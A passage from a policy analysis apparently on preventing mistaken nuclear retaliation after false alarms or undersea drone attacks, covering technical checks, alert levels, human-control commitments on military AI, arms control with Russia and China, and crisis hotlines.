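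Good evidence would not guarantee agreement. In a background paper for the roundtable, Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist, recalls the first Soviet nuclear test in August 1949. American aircraft detected radioactive material in the air, but analysts disagreed about whether it came from a weapon or a man-made accident. President Truman seems to have doubted well after 1949 that the Soviet Union had the bomb. A president who is already sure of the culprit might likewise ignore evidence that points elsewhere.

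Waiting would also carry risks. The attacker could use the time to destroy evidence or send another drone, so the victim would have to protect its other ports. Public pressure to retaliate might also grow the longer the government went without naming the attacker.

### The port explosion again

Suppose all these safeguards are in place when a nuclear weapon explodes in the American naval port. As before, satellites and radars have detected no missiles, six of the ten links to Washington are down, and the president cannot be reached.

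| Stage | What changes | Error that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| First minutes | Staff report a nuclear explosion, with the weapon type and owner unknown | Officials assume that Russia did it |
| Links to Washington fail | The system reports a communications fault and cannot launch | A surviving leader acts in haste |
| A false missile alarm follows | Staff check a sensor that shares no data or software with the first | The blast has also disabled that sensor |
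| AI summaries arrive | Labels show which claims came from a chatbot and what data it used | Someone repeats a claim without its label |
| Investigators collect debris | The government waits for two laboratories | Both reach the wrong conclusion |

The safeguards prevent the mistaken launch at Russia that the simple automatic rule produced. They also help if a false missile alarm follows soon afterwards. In the earlier example, such an alarm in a crisis meant a 91% chance of attack, but this would fall to 9% if an equally good, independent sensor detected nothing.

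Misattribution is harder to prevent. Suppose officials initially think there is a 60% chance that Russia was responsible for an attack. Weeks later, investigators find that the debris resembles material from a Russian weapon. They estimate an 80% chance of finding this if Russia was responsible and a 10% chance if it was not, perhaps because someone stole the material or built a similar weapon. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Russia was responsible rises to 92%. Waiting for evidence can therefore reduce the risk of retaliating against the wrong country, but not eliminate it. In this invented example, the risk falls from 40% to 8%.

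None of the safeguards would have detected the drone before it exploded, and requiring independent confirmation could have delayed a warning if only one hydrophone had picked it up. A navy could reduce this problem by setting a low threshold for sending a search aircraft and a much higher one for telling leaders that an attack was under way.

### Would the checks take too long?

Critics can fairly object that every extra check delays true warnings as well as false ones. How much the delay matters depends on the weapon. The table uses the earlier model of how long staff take to resolve an alarm, and shows the effect of a new safeguard that adds one minute each time.

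| Threat | Time for a decision | Alarms unresolved in time now | With one more minute of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile from a nearby submarine | 3.25 minutes | 40% | 53% |
| Long-range missile | 20 minutes | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Drone days from the coast | Days | Unknown | Almost no change |

The objection is therefore serious for missiles from nearby submarines but weak for drones still far out at sea. A drone already close to a harbour falls between the two. Port authorities might have only minutes to react, but they could sound a local alarm and move people to shelter without waiting for the checks that should come before a nuclear response.

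Staff could also save time by running checks simultaneously instead of one after another. A safeguard that quickly exposed false alarms might shorten the average assessment, even if it lengthened some. Without current figures on how long crews take, outsiders cannot tell whether the time saved would exceed the time added.

### When approval becomes a formality

Most of these safeguards end with a person reviewing the evidence and approving the next step. The Nuclear Threat Initiative doubts that this is enough, because it is unclear what human control means if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments, or if AI leaves so little time to decide that people need AI to keep up. Saltini and Pan argued in War on the Rocks in 2024 that human oversight does not stop operators from trusting a machine too much or too little. Su and colleagues cite their warning that, without benchmarks, pledges of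 human control offer "little more than an illusion of safety".

One possible benchmark is how often crews reject false alarms in realistic exercises. This is an inference from the roundtable's advice to test people and software together. If a crew rejected 36 of the 40 false alarms a navy put into a year of exercises, its long-run rejection rate would probably lie between about 76% and 97%. A crew that approved almost everything would be easy to identify, and its commanders could look for the cause in its training, workload or the way the software presents its answers.

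Exercises that test whether crews reject false alarms would have to run on separate equipment, because the 1979 failure involved false alarms on live screens. They would also need to include simulations of real attacks, or crews could score perfectly by rejecting every alarm. Even then, crews who know that some exercise alarms are false will look harder for mistakes than they would in a real crisis, so they would probably reject a smaller share of false alarms in a crisis than in the exercises.

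## What can changes in nuclear posture and agreements between states add?

Technical safeguards should stop most false alarms before they reach leaders, but some will probably get through. Their effects depend on a state's nuclear posture, meaning how it bases its forces, how ready it keeps them and when it plans to use them. A government can change its posture on its own. Agreements with rivals could prevent some undersea alarms, but they are harder to reach and to check.

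### Waiting for the explosion

A state that gives up launch on warning retaliates only after nuclear weapons have exploded. A false missile alarm then does much less harm, because within about half an hour it will be clear that no missiles have arrived. After an undersea attack, the government would also have to wait for evidence of who was responsible.

Critics of waiting argue that it could weaken deterrence and invite an attack. The United States keeps about 400 missiles in silos whose positions are public, and an enemy who knew that they would never be launched before being hit might be more tempted to destroy them. Supporters of waiting reply that losing the silos would not disarm the country, because each silo missile carries one warhead, while American submarines carry roughly 1,000 in total. If half of those were at sea, about 500 warheads would survive even if the enemy destroyed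 every silo and every submarine in port.

A state that promises to wait before launching, and rewrites its plans and retrains its officers accordingly, is less likely to start a war by mistake, whether or not its rival believes that anything has changed. Its rival cannot verify the promise. Verification was also impossible in 1994, when Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries, and crews could have restored the targets within minutes.

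A promise not to use nuclear weapons first does not remove the risk of a launch on a false alarm. China repeated that promise in a November 2025 white paper, but Saalman notes that the paper also listed "strategic early warning" and "rapid response" among the capabilities China was building. If China launched on a false alarm, it would be striking first, though its leaders would think they were retaliating.

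### Forces that can survive

Waiting is much safer for a state whose forces can survive an attack, but forces that are well hidden today may become easier to find. Su and colleagues warn that a state might adopt launch on warning if a rival's AI made it doubt its ability to retaliate after an attack. Better submarine tracking could therefore make false missile alarms more dangerous.

A state can reduce this risk by hiding its forces in more than one way. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an enemy could find and destroy a state's only submarine at sea. Adding a second submarine would cut the chance of losing every submarine at sea to 1%, but only if finding one did not help the enemy find the other. If the same new sensor exposed both, the chance would still be 10%. That sensor would not expose missiles on trucks, but these have other weaknesses and would be expensive for a country like Britain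 that does not already have them.

### Lower alert levels

Lowering alert levels makes a mistaken launch less likely because weapons take longer to launch. Technicians can remove the warheads from missiles or, more cheaply, set a safety switch in each silo that someone has to reverse by hand. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers and 450 older missiles off alert. About a week later the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that some 500 Soviet missiles would also come off alert. Neither leader waited for a treaty. If a missile takes several hours to return to alert, it cannot be launched during a false alarm that lasts half an hour, like that of 3 June 1980.

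Critics worry that a crisis could start a race to put the missiles back on alert. Each side would see the other's technicians at work, and whichever finished first might be tempted to strike. The danger depends partly on how many warheads each missile carries. Suppose each side has 400 missiles off alert and can restore 20 a day. A side that started two days early would have 40 ready when the other began. With one warhead each, those 40 could threaten only a tenth of the other side's silos, but with ten each they could threaten all 400. Submarines at sea also reduce the temptation to strike first, because they could retaliate even if every silo were lost.

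Inspectors could confirm that a missile in a silo had no warhead, but not that it would still have none a week later. They could not inspect a missile submarine on patrol without giving away its position. Lower alert levels would help less with a suspected underwater drone than with a missile alarm, because the search for the drone could last for days, giving both sides time to return their missiles to alert.

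### What have states promised about human control?

Governments have recently promised more about AI than about alert levels. On 16 November 2024, China and the United States affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This wording covers only the decision, so an AI system could supply all the evidence behind it without breaking the promise.

France and Britain have a broader policy. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on AI in nuclear command, quotes their commitment to human control and involvement in actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions. "Informing" presumably includes warnings and advice. The United States used similar language in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. But Saalman thinks American policy may be changing, because the Trump administration published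 no official review in 2025 and has put competitiveness in AI ahead of regulation.

In the resolution it adopted on 1 December 2025, the General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". In American usage, the term "nuclear command, control and communications" includes early warning, but according to Su and colleagues, China uses it mainly for the software and applications in its command-and-control systems. Two governments could therefore accept the same wording and disagree about whether it covers a sonar classifier.

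The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and every nuclear weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research institute. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States and Russia had also voted against it in committee. American diplomats complained that a companion resolution on military AI could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". They objected to international regulation, so the vote does not show that Washington has given up human control.

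In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi reached a new understanding on military AI in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later described it on television, using "SI" (superintelligence), the administration's term for advanced AI. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". This wording covers more than nuclear weapons, but it may not cover early warning, because a warning is not obviously a decision or an action. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

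| Commitment | Does it cover warning and advice? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Yes, through "informing" | A later administration can change it |
| French and British policy | Yes, through "informing" | No outside check |
| US–China statement, November 2024 | No, only the decision to use nuclear weapons | No agreed definition of human control |
| US defence law for 2025 | Not explicitly; its focus is on carrying out the president's decision | It states a policy and sets no technical test |
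| UN resolution, December 2025 | Probably, but definitions differ | Not binding, and no nuclear weapon state voted for it |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | Unclear | No explanation of how it would work |

Some states remain outside even the looser agreements. China and India did not endorse a 2023 call for responsible military AI, which 58 states backed, or a more detailed 2024 plan, which 63 backed. In its 2025 white paper, China returned to promising human control over "relevant weapon systems", without specifying nuclear ones. Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026) reports that the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control of those weapons in December 2026, at a conference the nuclear powers did not attend.

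AI is being brought into work that the narrower promises do not cover. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission because they help analyse and interpret large amounts of data.

Even the broader promises might not prevent a false alarm. Humans were involved throughout the incident with the Chinese ship, since an analyst sent the mistaken report and officers prepared the boarding. A more useful commitment would specify what the humans involved have to do. For example, states could agree that nobody would raise a nuclear alert based on an AI classification until a person had examined the original sensor data. Su and colleagues similarly want states to work out what human oversight means for each nuclear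 function.

Such a rule would be very hard to verify. States can count each other's silos by satellite, but they can't examine software that way, and a government could show inspectors one version of a program and run another. The incentive to cheat may be fairly weak, though, because a state that skips the check exposes itself to its own false alarms. The temptation would be greatest if leaders thought the check would take time they needed to save their forces.

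### Did New START cover Poseidon?

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, never limited Poseidon. It allowed each country 1,550 warheads on deployed intercontinental missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers, and Poseidon is none of these. Either side could bring up a "new kind" of strategic weapon for discussion in a joint commission, and American officials argued that this clause applied to some of Russia's new weapons. Russia replied that weapons without a ballistic trajectory fell outside the treaty's categories.

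Poseidon would have added little to the total. If Russia eventually had four submarines carrying six drones each, their 24 warheads would make up about 1.5% of the limit. The benefit of including it would have come from the treaty's data exchanges, notices and inspections, from which the United States might have learned how many drones existed and where Russia kept them. But inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

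New START expired in February 2026, and no new limits have replaced it. President Trump turned down Putin's offer to keep to the treaty's central limits during negotiations, according to *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026). His administration wanted an agreement that included China. The podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which would have run out in August. In September the Kremlin complained that talks were overdue (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

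In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin issued a declaration promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable, and Putin said the declaration would not force anyone to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026).

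The Arms Control Association proposes a freeze on the size of nuclear forces, "especially long-range missiles and bombers". A freeze could leave underwater drones unrestricted, as New START did, unless the negotiators named them explicitly.

The 1971 Seabed Treaty has limited relevance to underwater drones. It bans states from placing nuclear weapons on the ocean floor more than 12 nautical miles from the coast, so it might cover Skif, the reported seabed-launched version of Poseidon, if Russia fixed it to the bottom. But the United States has interpreted the treaty as allowing vehicles that can move through the water to rest on the seabed, as a submarine might. Russia could use the same interpretation to defend a waiting drone.

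### Notice of tests and deployments

Under a separate 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia give each other at least 24 hours' notice of launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles. The agreement did not expire with New START, but it does not cover Poseidon. The simplest undersea measure would be to extend it to Poseidon tests. Russia would announce the dates and general area of a test, and the United States would pass the notice to its sonar crews. That step failed in Russia in 1995, when a launch notice did not reach radar crews.

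Suppose, using invented numbers, that navies detect 1,000 Poseidons over many years and that 990 of them are tests. If Russia announced 90% of its tests in advance, crews could quickly explain 891 detections. Of the remaining 109, 10 would not be tests, so the chance that an unannounced drone was on some other mission would be about 9%, compared with 1% if Russia announced no tests. Advance notice would prevent many alarms, but a test that Russia forgot to announce would cause more concern. An attacker could also announce a test as cover, so crews would still have to track the drone and check that it stayed in the declared area.

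Russia has a good reason to refuse, because American ships and submarines would gather near the test area and record the drone's sound, which would help them recognise it later. A notice covering a large area and several days would reveal less, but the United States could then confidently attribute fewer contacts to the test.

Getting Russia to give notice of deployments would be even harder, because a carrier submarine is useful to Russia only if others don't know where it is. Russia could instead declare how many drones each submarine can carry, and perhaps announce when a submarine leaves port, which may be visible in satellite images anyway.

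### Drones near missile submarines

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea already requires submarines and other underwater vehicles to travel on the surface and show their flag in another state's territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from the coast. The United States and the Soviet Union also agreed in 1972 that their warships and aircraft would not simulate attacks on each other, and they met regularly to discuss incidents, but they did not write that agreement with underwater drones in mind.

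States could agree to keep their military drones out of zones around each other's submarine bases. Research institutes could register their vehicles and announce surveys near these zones, and owners could fit beacons that answer a coded sound. These ideas are inferred from the difficulty of classifying underwater vehicles and are not existing agreements. They would make harmless vehicles easier to identify, but a spying drone would not carry a beacon, and its owner could deny sending it.

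Submarines on patrol would be much harder to protect. A forbidden zone around a hidden submarine would reveal roughly where it was. States could promise not to trail each other's missile submarines at all, but each would be tempted to cheat because finding them could be very valuable in a war and the other state might never notice.

The United States would also have reason to reject such a promise, because trailing a carrier submarine is one of the few ways to learn that it has released a Poseidon. The *Khabarovsk* resembles Russia's ordinary missile submarines, so a rule that protected Russia's second-strike forces could also help hide its underwater drones. Negotiators could exempt declared Poseidon carriers from the rule, but an American submarine might have to follow a Russian one for some time to learn which type it was.

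### Hotlines and shared warning data

A 1971 agreement already covers part of the port scenario. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear explosion, if it could create a risk of nuclear war. They made the same promise about unidentified objects detected by missile warning systems, but not about those detected by sonar. The two countries have had a direct line between their leaders since 1963, and later added centres that exchange routine notices around the clock.

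A hotline is most useful when the caller can offer something the other side can check, so it is better for clearing up mistakes than for exposing attacks. If Russia simply denied owning a suspicious drone, that would prove very little. But if the drone were a Russian survey vehicle, Russia could admit this and order it to surface, provided the order could reach it.

A crisis channel also works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to create a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). If officials staff the AI channel properly, it could help with a false alarm that began in software. A suspicious sonar contact might belong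 in the military channel instead, and the two governments would need to decide which channel to use before a crisis.

If states shared warning data, their officials could discuss the data as well as each other's assurances. Russian and American officers watched missile warning data together for several weeks at a base in Colorado around New Year 2000, when both governments feared that the date change would cause computer faults. In June 2000, Clinton and Putin agreed to build a permanent centre in Moscow, but disputes over matters such as taxes and legal liability helped to delay it, and it never opened.

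Navies would be even less willing to share sonar data, because the data would show where their hydrophones were and how well they worked. A rival could then route its submarines around them. States could more easily share the positions of civilian vehicles, or jointly examine records from the test ban treaty's hydroacoustic stations after an explosion. The stations belong to an international network, so neither side would have to reveal a secret sensor.

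### Could states ban weapons like Poseidon?

A ban on nuclear-armed underwater drones would remove the most dangerous explanation for some undersea contacts. As a partial precedent, Bush and Gorbachev promised in 1991 to remove short-range nuclear weapons from their warships and attack submarines, including Soviet nuclear torpedoes. They could make these promises quickly because they didn't include inspections. American officials have since accused Russia of breaking some of the commitments it made at that time, which shows the drawback of leaving inspections out.

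Russia would want something in return. Putin presented Poseidon in 2018 as an answer to American missile defences, so he might demand limits on those defences, which the Trump administration is trying to expand. Russia might also agree to a cap more readily than a ban, since it has already paid for the carrier submarines.

Verification would be easiest for those submarines, which satellites can already watch in port. Inspectors could count the launch tubes and check whether workers had sealed or removed them. The drones would be much harder to count, because a 24-metre vehicle fits inside an ordinary warehouse. Russia might also be able to lay a seabed version from a surface ship. Almost any vessel could carry smaller weapons like the Haeil, so reliable verification seems impossible for them without inspections inside North Korea.

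The verification a limit needs depends on what a state could gain by cheating. Russia already has hundreds of long-range missiles, so six hidden Poseidon drones would barely change the military balance. A limit could therefore be worthwhile for preserving that balance even if inspectors missed a few. But a navy that suspected one hidden drone would have to treat an unidentified contact as a possible nuclear weapon, so preventing false alarms would require much stricter verification.
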